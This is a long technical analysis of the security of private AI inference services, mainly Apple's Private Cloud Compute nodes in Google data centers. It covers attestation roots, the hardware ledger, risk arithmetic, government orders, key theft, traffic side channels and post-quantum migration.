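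Keeping a conversation on one node makes exposure rarer but more serious. A user who has one 20-message conversation a day has a 31% chance of exposure in a year if each conversation stays on one node, compared with 99.9% if the messages are sent as separate requests. But each exposure then reveals 20 connected messages, which are far more likely to show who wrote them. On average, about seven messages a year are exposed in either case.

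Stateless processing is not always safer. Meta's servers keep no history, so the phone resends the earlier conversation with every request. If each turn of a 20-turn conversation goes to a new node, a compromised node has 20 chances to receive most of it. But a node that keeps state gives an attacker more time, and one who breaks in halfway through the conversation may also be able to read the earlier messages. The limit on what Apple's agent keeps is therefore an important protection.

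If the phone relies on transitive trust and checks only the first node, its records might include only that node. An audit of those records would then miss any bias in how the system chooses the other nodes.

The choice of tool could also restore some of the targeting that diffusion is meant to prevent. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 nodes can run a particular tool, and the attacker's 10 compromised nodes are all among them. A request that uses the tool once has a 10% chance of exposure, a hundred times the usual 0.1%. The attacker still couldn't target a particular user, but could target a kind of request, such as those that include video. Providers can reduce this risk by letting every node run every tool, though this uses their hardware less efficiently.

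Apple's guide also lists private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record from a server without revealing which record. This protects an agent's lookups outside the trusted nodes, but it doesn't reduce the number of trusted nodes that read the user's data. Apple runs agentic tool use and complex reasoning on its servers at Google, so the requests likely to involve the most nodes also leave Apple's own data centers.

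## Running private inference in another company's data center

When an iPhone sends a request to a server Apple uses at Google, Apple still decides which software may read the request. But Google owns the server and controls who can reach it, and Apple designed none of the server's main chips.

Apple signed a multi-year agreement with Google in January 2026 covering AI models and cloud infrastructure, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). The two companies built Apple's newest models together, and the most capable cloud model runs on Nvidia chips at Google, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ, calls the result "the engineering solution to a business dependency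 problem". He is probably right about Apple's motive, though the engineering could still be good.

### Who makes and vouches for each layer

Apple's own nodes depend mainly on one chip. In EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), Apple describes the trusted computing base as that chip and its software stack. The nodes at Google depend on chips from three companies, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026). Intel's TDX isolates the confidential VM on the main processor, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs run the model in confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip checks the machine as it starts.

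Some entries in the last column of the table are inferences from who holds the relevant keys.

| Layer | Apple's own nodes | Nodes at Google | Who vouches for it at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Apple | Intel | Intel |
| AI chip | Part of the same Apple chip | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Startup security | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan chip | Google |
| Host software | Apple | Apple and Google | Apple, which approves it |
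| Software that runs the model | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Owner of the server | Apple | Google | Google, with an entry in Apple's ledger |
| Building | Apple or a colocation company | Google | Google |

Titan is a small, low-power controller that Google puts on servers, network equipment and other data-center hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). It identifies the machine and measures its firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Titan as sitting between the boot flash, which holds the machine's first firmware, and the components that load it. An implant like Trammell Hudson's, which changes firmware as a controller reads it, would have to sit between Titan and those components to escape this check.

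Titan cannot attest to what runs inside Intel's protected area. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes how a module in the Intel processor measures the confidential VM and a protected component, the quoting enclave, creates the key that signs those measurements. Google can install the processor, but it cannot forge this signature without a stolen key or Intel's help.

Nvidia, the GPU vendor, makes the boldest claim, that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data and that a system can verify that nobody has tampered with the infrastructure before it receives anything sensitive. Attestation can't support such a broad claim, because it would not reveal a probe on the circuit board.

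### Why Apple also checks the host

An ordinary confidential VM is designed to keep out the machine's host software, on the assumption that it is hostile. Apple also wants the host software checked. According to Converge Digest, Krstić described an environment in which both the VM and its host must attest, in the June 2026 talk where he presented his security levels.

Checking the host makes some of the recent attacks on memory harder, though it does not repair Intel's memory encryption. TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system, and DDRop relies on the attacker's software once the interposer is in place. A technician who fits a similar device to one of Apple's servers at Google would therefore also have to get malicious host software past Titan and Apple's approval.

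Apple lists three further precautions inside the software:

- A separate process, cut off from the rest of the system, does the first reading of data that arrives from the network. If a malformed request takes over that process, the attacker still has to break out of it.
- Software that serves many requests restarts after a short time. Suppose it handles one request a second. An attacker who hijacked it for a day could read 86,400 prompts, but only 600 if it restarted every ten minutes and the attacker had to break in again. (Apple does not give the real interval.)
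- The keys that attestation vouches for are in their own confidential VM, which takes no input from outside. An attacker who breaks into the software running the model can read what passes through it but shouldn't be able to carry off the keys.

All three limit the damage from a software bug, but they do much less against someone who can read the server's memory directly, because the key VM has to keep its secrets in memory too.

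### What a hardware ledger proves

Apple's ledger of Google hardware is append-only, so Apple can't delete the entry for a broken server. It would have to add another entry that marks the server as retired.

The calculations about spreading requests depend on knowing which machines are in the fleet, and the ledger provides that list. In the earlier example, an attacker had compromised 10 of 10,000 nodes, so a request had a 0.1% chance of reaching one of them. If the attacker could secretly add 1,000 more compromised machines, the chance would rise to 1,010/11,000, or about 9%. With a ledger, those machines would appear as 1,000 new entries, and anyone comparing the ledger with Apple's purchases could ask where they came from.

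| Attack | What a careful reader of the ledger would find |
|---|---|
| A fake server uses a stolen Intel key | No entry for that server |
| An insider adds a server for one afternoon | An entry that nobody can delete afterwards |
| Someone swaps an approved server for another | A mismatch, if the entry includes a key locked inside the original |
| A factory adds an implant before enrollment | A normal entry |
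| A technician fits an interposer during a repair | The same entry as before |

As the last two rows show, a ledger can establish which machines belong to the fleet but not whether they have been tampered with. Finding an implant still requires inspecting the machine. Apple inspects its own nodes, but its June 2026 announcement does not describe a similar inspection of Google's machines.

Apple says that it maintains the ledger, but not where the information in it comes from. InfoQ goes further, describing the ledger as a way for Apple to track every component independently of Google's attestation. Google buys and installs the servers, so unless Apple sends people to inspect them, much of the information presumably comes from Google or its suppliers. If some of that information were false, the ledger would still record it permanently, and its tamper evidence would not reveal the error.

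The ledger's value also depends on who can read it. Apple calls it cryptographically verifiable but does not say whether outsiders can verify it, or whether phones check it before they send a prompt. A private ledger would help Apple monitor Google, but it would do little for a user who is worried about Apple, because Apple could approve an extra server and nobody outside would see the entry.

A ledger is probably most useful after someone discovers an attack. If an inspector finds an implant on one circuit board, a ledger of parts can show which other servers have boards from the same batch, and Apple can take them all out of service. Without a reliable list, some of those servers might keep handling prompts for months.

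### Requiring two vendors to vouch for the software

Apple's other supply-chain measure requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to copy out users' data. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Krstić presented this as a way to reduce the trust placed even in the hardware supplier.

Suppose the two roots are Intel's and Google's, and an agency buys an Intel server, steals its attestation key with an attack like TEE.fail, and sets up a fake node on its own premises.

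1. The fake node claims to run software that Apple has approved.
2. The agency signs this claim with the stolen Intel key, so Intel's half of the evidence looks correct.
3. The node also needs evidence from a Titan chip, which the agency doesn't have, so the check fails.

The agency might try to get the missing evidence by forwarding the challenge to a real server at Google. The defense works only if the two statements describe the same machine. Researchers defeated a similar check in 2025 by pairing a forged processor attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A ledger could help if each entry recorded which Titan chip and Intel processor belong together. Apple has not said that the entries record this, or which components need two roots.

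Two roots of trust also don't help if a chip misbehaves while running approved software. If a Blackwell GPU had a hidden circuit that copied every prompt, Intel and Google could both truthfully confirm that the server's software was correct while the GPU kept copying prompts.

### How independent the vendors are

A second root of trust is valuable only if it is unlikely to fail together with the first. Suppose each root has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

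0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Now suppose that half of each root's risk comes from a shared cause. There is a 0.5% chance that the shared cause occurs and breaks both. If it doesn't, each root still has a 0.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

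| Share of each root's risk that has a common cause | Chance that two roots both fail | Chance that three roots all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If just 1% of the risk has a common cause, the chance that both vendors fail doubles. A third vendor with the same overlap helps only a little, and if the overlap is 50%, it hardly helps at all. Apple would therefore gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding another signature.

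One possible shared cause is a chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, while Intel makes its server processors mostly in its own plants. A dishonest worker at one company therefore could not easily alter both chips. That separation would disappear if Apple paired the GPU with another chip from TSMC.

Shared designs and firmware are harder to notice. Google Cloud lists Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-center chips, as part of its security architecture. If two vendors build the same Caliptra code into their chips, one bug could break both. Open designs also let more people look for such bugs, so sharing one may make failures less likely overall but more likely to affect both vendors' chips when they occur.

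Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. If the US government can lawfully compel one of them to help, it can probably compel another, and the 0.01% figure then means very little. A foreign intelligence service without that power would have to recruit people or break hardware at two companies separately, so the vendors are much closer to independent when it is the attacker.

Google is a special case because it makes Titan and runs the data center. If the two roots of trust are Intel's and Google's, only Intel's protects against Google itself. An attacker who controls Titan and has access to the server needs to defeat only one more root, so the chance of success in this example is 1% instead of 0.01%. Using Nvidia's root instead of Google's would avoid this where the GPU can attest to the software in question.

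Google faces the same problem of independence with its other customers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service in which several companies can analyze data together, can now have Intel check the attestation instead of Google. This takes Google out of the decision, but on an Intel server, Intel then makes the chip and also judges its evidence, so a flaw or an order at Intel could affect both the chip and the check.

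Apple's arrangement still protects users from the data-center owner better than Google's Private AI Compute did at launch, when Google alone could approve a malicious server. To read prompts sent to Apple's nodes, Google would have to defeat the other vendor's root of trust or tamper with the hardware.

### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

The table compares what Apple promised in June for the servers at Google with the public evidence six months later.

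| Promise in June 2026 | Public evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| Run demanding requests at Google | Delivered |
| Give more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit | Delivered in Krstić's talk |
| Reach the complete set of protections | No clear confirmation |
| Update the security guide and research program | Guide revised in July, but no clear sign that it covers Google's hardware |
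| Publish all binaries and open live nodes to researchers | No clear confirmation for the servers at Google |

People were using the Google servers before the end of summer. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that by July 6, iOS 26 and the upcoming iOS 27 had a popup that asks for permission before sending data to Google's cloud, and that some iOS 26 apps were already using it. The popup is an improvement on macOS 15.4, which chose between the device and the cloud without telling the user. But Apple had not said which protections the servers still lacked, so users could not have known this when deciding whether to press "allow".

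The next day, ConductAtlas recorded the revision of Apple's security guide that added agents and long conversations. This record does not show that Apple had documented the Intel, Nvidia and Titan hardware, the ledger, or how two roots of trust combine.

Apple released its new Siri as a beta in September, and Observer reported that it was still in beta in November. At the launch, Apple said that "outside experts can continue to verify this privacy promise at any time", according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. This reasonably describes Apple's own nodes, whose software researchers have been able to study since 2024. It is true of the servers at Google only if researchers already had the binaries, tools and live nodes that Apple promised in June.

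The audits do not resolve this either, because the latest one that Apple had listed by July covers a period that ended before Apple announced the servers at Google. An auditor could now check how machines enter the ledger, who approves the entries, and whether Apple inspects Google's hardware. That would be more useful to outsiders than another description of the design.

### The critics' case and the companies' answers

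flyingpenguin's blog post on the June announcement, *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, criticizes Apple for repeating the same privacy promise after replacing the hardware behind it. According to the post, the new nodes lack the Secure Enclave, the protections were incomplete, and outsiders cannot rebuild the software from source code to confirm that it matches what the servers run.

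The complaint about reproducible builds is the strongest, because a summer ramp-up would not fix it. Apple has responded that it will publish all the binaries. Researchers then do not have to trust Apple's source code, but they have to look for backdoors in machine code, which is slow.

flyingpenguin also claims that Apple uses the same protected hardware in which Trail of Bits found eight severe flaws at Meta. That comparison goes too far. Both companies use Nvidia GPUs, but Meta's system runs on AMD processors, and many of the flaws were in Meta's own software and checks. The audit is a good reason to expect mistakes in a new system of this kind, but it is not evidence that Apple made the same ones.

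Google contributes to transparency through the host software, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say it built with Apple as open source so that outsiders can inspect it. Outside inspection matters more here than in an ordinary cloud service because Apple relies on the host to keep attackers from exploiting hardware weaknesses.

Research access can help outsiders find serious flaws that the operator missed. In August 2026, Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrator privileges and redirect telemetry, the data that servers report about their own operation, according to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

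Apple promised researchers the same depth of access to the servers at Google as they have to Apple's own system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* set that standard in 2024 with a detailed guide and rewards for finding flaws. Apple also provides a virtual environment in which researchers can run its node software on a Mac. A Mac has no TDX, Blackwell GPU or Titan chip, so testing how these parts work together requires the live nodes that Apple promised to provide in research mode. Even those would mostly help researchers find software flaws. If an agency has put an implant in one of 10,000 servers, a researcher with access to a different server will not find it.

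Critics also object that users now have more companies to trust. Whether that makes the system weaker depends on the attack. Suppose each of three chipmakers has a 1% chance of shipping a chip that secretly leaks data, and that any one such chip is enough to expose a prompt. The chance of exposure is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03,

or 3%, compared with 1% for a server with chips from one company. For this attack, the critics are right. For a forged attestation that has to fool two vendors' roots, the extra company helps, and the chance falls well below 1% if their failures are mostly independent. Apple's two-vendor rule therefore answers part of the objection, and inspection and spreading requests have to deal with the rest.

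Sandhu also asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. An order to hand over stored prompts should produce nothing readable if the nodes keep no data and Google has no keys. An order to let officers into the server room is more worrying, since Google could comply without Apple's cooperation. As of July, the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions house the servers, so users could not tell which country's officers might seek entry.

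## Risks that remain when the hardware is genuine

Police officers who enter a server room still have to defeat the server's hardware protections. A government can avoid that work, without tampering with any hardware, by ordering the company to hand over data or change its software. A software bug, a thief with the right signing key or an eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi can also expose data without anyone touching a server.

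### Britain's order to Apple

The best-documented order of this kind concerns backups rather than AI. Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary, the interior minister, to give a company a technical capability notice. The civil-liberties group Liberty (2026) describes these notices as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. Once a notice has made access possible, the authorities use warrants or other authorizations to obtain particular people's data.

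Britain gave Apple its first notice in January 2025, demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing, the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world. In February Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that adds end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of iCloud data. Without it, Apple keeps the keys and can answer valid legal requests, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains.

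Britain dropped the first demand after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, then issued a second notice limited to British users. City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* dates the second notice to September 2025, while *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, dates it to July.

The government refused to confirm that any notice existed, and the law barred Apple from discussing one in detail. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance complaints, confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security. According to Crane's *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026), they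 inferred that the government had itself authorized press briefings on the subject. The details of the notice remain secret, and the final hearing should be in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

In *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted* (Henrys, 2026), a government spokesperson says that Britain supports strong encryption but that police need access to communications when necessary and proportionate. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International argues in City AM that hostile states and criminals could exploit any weakness Apple built for Britain. Her argument also applies to private inference, because if the same node software serves users in many countries, a backdoor meant for British users would also run on servers that handle everyone else's prompts.

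### Stored data and altered software

An order for stored prompts should produce very little from Private Cloud Compute, because its nodes delete each request's data after replying. The user's other data may be much easier to obtain. Suppose someone in London asks the model to summarize a note stored in iCloud. The node deletes its copy, but the note stays in iCloud. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple has the key, so the government could get the note from iCloud.

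To collect future prompts, Apple would have to change the software on its nodes or on the user's phone. Phones send prompts only to nodes running software listed in the public log, so Apple would have to log the altered node software. The new code might hash each name in a prompt, compare the result with a stored hash, and send out any prompt that matched. Researchers who reverse-engineered the release might not learn whose name the stored hash represented, but they could find the code that made the comparison and sent the data.

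A government might also forbid Apple to publish the altered release. The log would then list software that outside researchers could not examine, and after 90 days they would ask why. In the British case, official confirmation came 22 months after the first notice. A log could expose an order much sooner, but only if someone recognizes the backdoor.

| Order | Main defense | How an outsider could notice |
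|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored prompts | Nodes delete them after replying | Researchers can check the software for code that keeps data |
| Hand over connection records | The relay cannot read the prompt, and Apple does not see the address | Probably only through a leak or a court case |
| Add a backdoor to the nodes | Phones refuse software that is not in the log | Researchers can find it in the published release |
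| Add a backdoor to one user's phone | None in the cloud system | Someone has to examine that phone |

A company can also withdraw a feature instead of weakening it, as Apple did with Advanced Data Protection. Users can see that the feature is gone, but they lose its protection.

### Misuse of the provider's signing keys

A dishonest employee or an intruder could misuse the keys a provider uses to vouch for its own servers. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and signs their software, so this is a fair objection to trusting Apple as a whole. But someone who steals only one key still needs other things to read a prompt. The table lists them, as inferred from how the system works.

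| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What the thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Node certificate authority's key | Certify an ordinary computer as an approved node | A way to steer requests to it |
| Node software key | Sign altered software | A certified node to run it on, and a matching log entry |
| Log's signing key | Show phones an entry that researchers never see | A certified node running the hidden software, and control over what phones receive |
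| Phone software key | Sign phone software that skips the checks | A way to install it on the phone |

The certificate authority's key is the most dangerous of the three server keys if stolen. A thief could create a new key on any computer, certify it, and use it to sign a false attestation that approved software is running.

Apple's main defense is to keep this key in offline security modules and to look for certificates issued outside a ceremony. EY has audited both controls. To find such certificates, an outsider would have to compare the nodes that phones report with a complete list of approved nodes. The hardware ledger for the servers at Google might provide that list, if Apple lets outsiders read it.

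The key that signs node software is less useful to a thief by itself. Apple approves the list of permitted programs for each node, and the Secure Enclave loads the list so that nobody can change it while the node is running. If the thief used the key to approve another program, the node's measurements would change, and phones would reject the node unless the new measurements were in the log.

### Flaws in approved software

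Approved software can still leak data by mistake, often through an error log that records part of a user's request. Apple's nodes have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined types of log entries and metrics can leave them. Trail of Bits pointed out in June 2024 that nobody could fully judge this protection without knowing which fields Apple allows. That October, Apple published source code for the program that filters the logs.

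Attackers could also exploit bugs in the software that runs the model. Apple wrote the parts that manage and distribute inference work in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors. Apple also avoids just-in-time compilation, which creates code while the software runs and has often led to serious flaws. However, Trail of Bits expected the code for Apple's graphics processors to use Metal, which lacks Swift's memory protections.

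Genuine hardware can still have flaws that expose data. LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits disclosed in 2024, lets one program read data that another has left in a graphics processor's memory, including a language model's output. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable that June, while Nvidia's hardware was not affected. The attacker has to share a machine with the victim, so Trail of Bits thought that target diffusion might reduce the danger in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Target diffusion is meant to stop attackers from steering a chosen user's requests to a particular machine.

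A server can leak information about prompts when it saves work by keeping part of its calculations for one prompt and reusing them for a similar one. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker on the same node can send guesses and time the answers, because the server answers faster when a guess resembles another user's prompt. Deleting everything between requests prevents this attack, but a node that keeps state for a long conversation needs to separate users carefully.

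Outside researchers are the main check on all of these flaws. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, $250,000 for a remote attack that gets request data out of the protected system, and $50,000 for accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake. Its virtual research environment runs the same application software as a real node but uses an adapted kernel and virtualized graphics. Researchers who test only there could miss a flaw like LeftoverLocals in the real graphics hardware.

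Training on users' requests would create another way for data to leak. Trail of Bits notes that a model can retain training data, so Apple could not keep its promise to retain nothing if it trained models on those requests in Private Cloud Compute. Apple's design covers only inference. If Apple added training, it would have to record the new software in the log, where researchers could look for code that updates the weights or exports prompts.

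### What encrypted replies reveal

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a reply can still see the size of each packet and when it arrives. Chatbots often send a reply while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so if it adds 30 bytes, packets of 33, 37 and 32 bytes contain 3, 7 and 2 bytes of text.

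McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these patterns reveal what a conversation is about. Both work at Microsoft. Their attacker only listens, as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could. For each of 28 commercial language models, they did the following:

1. They chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic, wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help, and sent each version 100 times.
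2. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each.
3. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets and trained three kinds of classifier to recognize the topic.
4. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that had not been used in training.

They also added random spaces to the questions so that saved answers would not distort the results.

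McDonald and Bar Or scored the attack by combining precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. A perfect score is 100%. In their table of results, the attack scores above 98% on 12 of the 28 models, although they give the number as 17 in the text. It scores 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

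The paper projects how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the projection gives 100% precision at 20% recall. An agency monitoring a million conversations would then flag about 20 of the roughly 100 on the topic, and no others.

That projection is probably too optimistic for the attacker. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions would explain the drop. It would correspond to 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations, which gives a precision of

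0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%.

A result of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a few thousand tries. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 5,000, a test of this size would still show none 63% of the time, but precision at 20% recall would be only 9%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections. Even at 9% precision, an agency would have a short list of people to watch, and it could become more certain by observing several conversations from each person.

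They tested three ways to hide the patterns. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Mitigation | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk. Fake packets do not slow the reply but typically double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random text, which McDonald and Bar Or thought probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

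The study covered ordinary AI services, not private inference systems. But encryption between the node and the phone does not by itself hide a reply's length, so a private service that sends tokens one by one without padding could leak in the same way. Anonymous routing would not help, because the eavesdropper is listening on the user's own connection. A summary that arrives in one piece should reveal much less, mainly its total length and how long it took.

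Listening leaves no trace on the phone or the server, so neither the user nor the provider would notice. An outsider can still measure the weakness without access to the provider's servers, by recording a test phone's traffic and repeating the experiment. This would be a useful test of Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems.

### Outside tools and the user's phone

A private inference system can protect data only while the data stays inside it. If a user asks an assistant which nearby pharmacies stock a particular HIV drug, the assistant has to send the search company the name of the drug and a rough location. If the assistant books an appointment, the clinic also needs the user's name. The search company and the clinic can keep what they receive, and a court can order them to hand it over.

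The best defense is to send as little as possible and to ask the user first. Meta's limits on WhatsApp's web searches reduce what a search can leak, but a home address or a diagnosis can still fit in a 100-character query. Users can see the queries, so they can notice unnecessary disclosures, but this is harder when an agent contacts many tools during a long task. For such tasks, the provider could give the user a record of what each tool received, and researchers could check the released software to see whether that record is complete.

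The user's phone contains the prompt before encryption and the reply after decryption. Spyware with enough access can read both, and no check on the server will detect it, because the phone sends ordinary, valid requests. Spyware that controls the operating system could also switch off the phone's checks and send prompts to any server. Apple has published source code for the program that performs these checks, but the code does not show whether a particular phone is running an altered copy.

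For a government interested in one person, spyware is probably the easier route. In the earlier example, the attacker had to spend $5 billion on altered servers for an even chance of catching one particular request. Spyware on a minister's phone could collect all the minister's requests, along with messages and photos that never go to an AI service. The defenses are measures on the phone itself, such as installing security updates promptly and limiting what apps can access. An expert may find traces of spyware by examining the phone, but a careful attacker can remove some of them.

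### Replacing the signatures under attestation

Every attestation relies on digital signatures that only the signer can produce. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

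The statement gives no reason to conclude that any attestation scheme is broken, but it makes it more important to know how quickly a provider could replace its signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Much of this kind of migration is done through software updates, but attestation depends partly on keys and code built into chips.

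| Part that depends on the signature algorithm | What replacing it requires |
|---|---|
| Phone's verification code and root keys | A software update, which some older phones may never receive |
| Firmware that signs attestations | A firmware update, if the chip can run the new algorithm |
| Certificate for each chip's key | A new key and certificate for every chip in service |
| Verification code and root key in read-only memory | Usually a new chip |

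The last row is the slowest because a chip's startup code often checks the signature on the first firmware it loads, and manufacturers can't replace startup code in read-only memory once they have made the chip. This applies to Apple, which says that its attestations build on an "immutable foundation" of hardware features. A data center may keep using a chip for years, and a new design takes time to develop, test and manufacture.

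Chips that can accept new firmware may still have trouble running post-quantum signature algorithms. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A small security chip needs enough memory to handle the larger signatures, and the protocols between components have to allow longer messages.

To get a new certificate, a chip would normally prove that its new key is genuine by signing the request with its old key. If attackers can already forge the old signatures, they can request certificates for their own keys. The provider therefore has to replace the certificates before the old signature algorithm is broken, or else check each server in person, much as Apple does in its certificate ceremony.

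Phones also have to stop accepting the old signatures. If a phone accepts both kinds, an attacker will forge the weaker one. But if a provider switches too early, phones will reject its older servers, so for a while it may have to run two groups of servers and send newer phones only to the upgraded ones.

A broken signature algorithm would let an attacker imitate any chip that used it, so it would do more damage than one stolen key. A list of approved chips would not help if the attacker could sign as a chip on it. Apple's two-vendor rule would not help either if both vendors used the same algorithm. Providers can reduce this risk by using a post-quantum signature for at least one of the two vendors' roots.

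An attacker who records encrypted prompts today can read them later if they learn to break the encryption, whereas learning to forge signatures later would not expose prompts already sent to an honest server. Providers should therefore upgrade the encryption of prompts first, which they can do largely in software. They should also start ordering chips with newer signatures early, because these take longest to arrive. Where a provider publishes its attestation evidence, outsiders can follow the change by checking which signature algorithm the certificates use.
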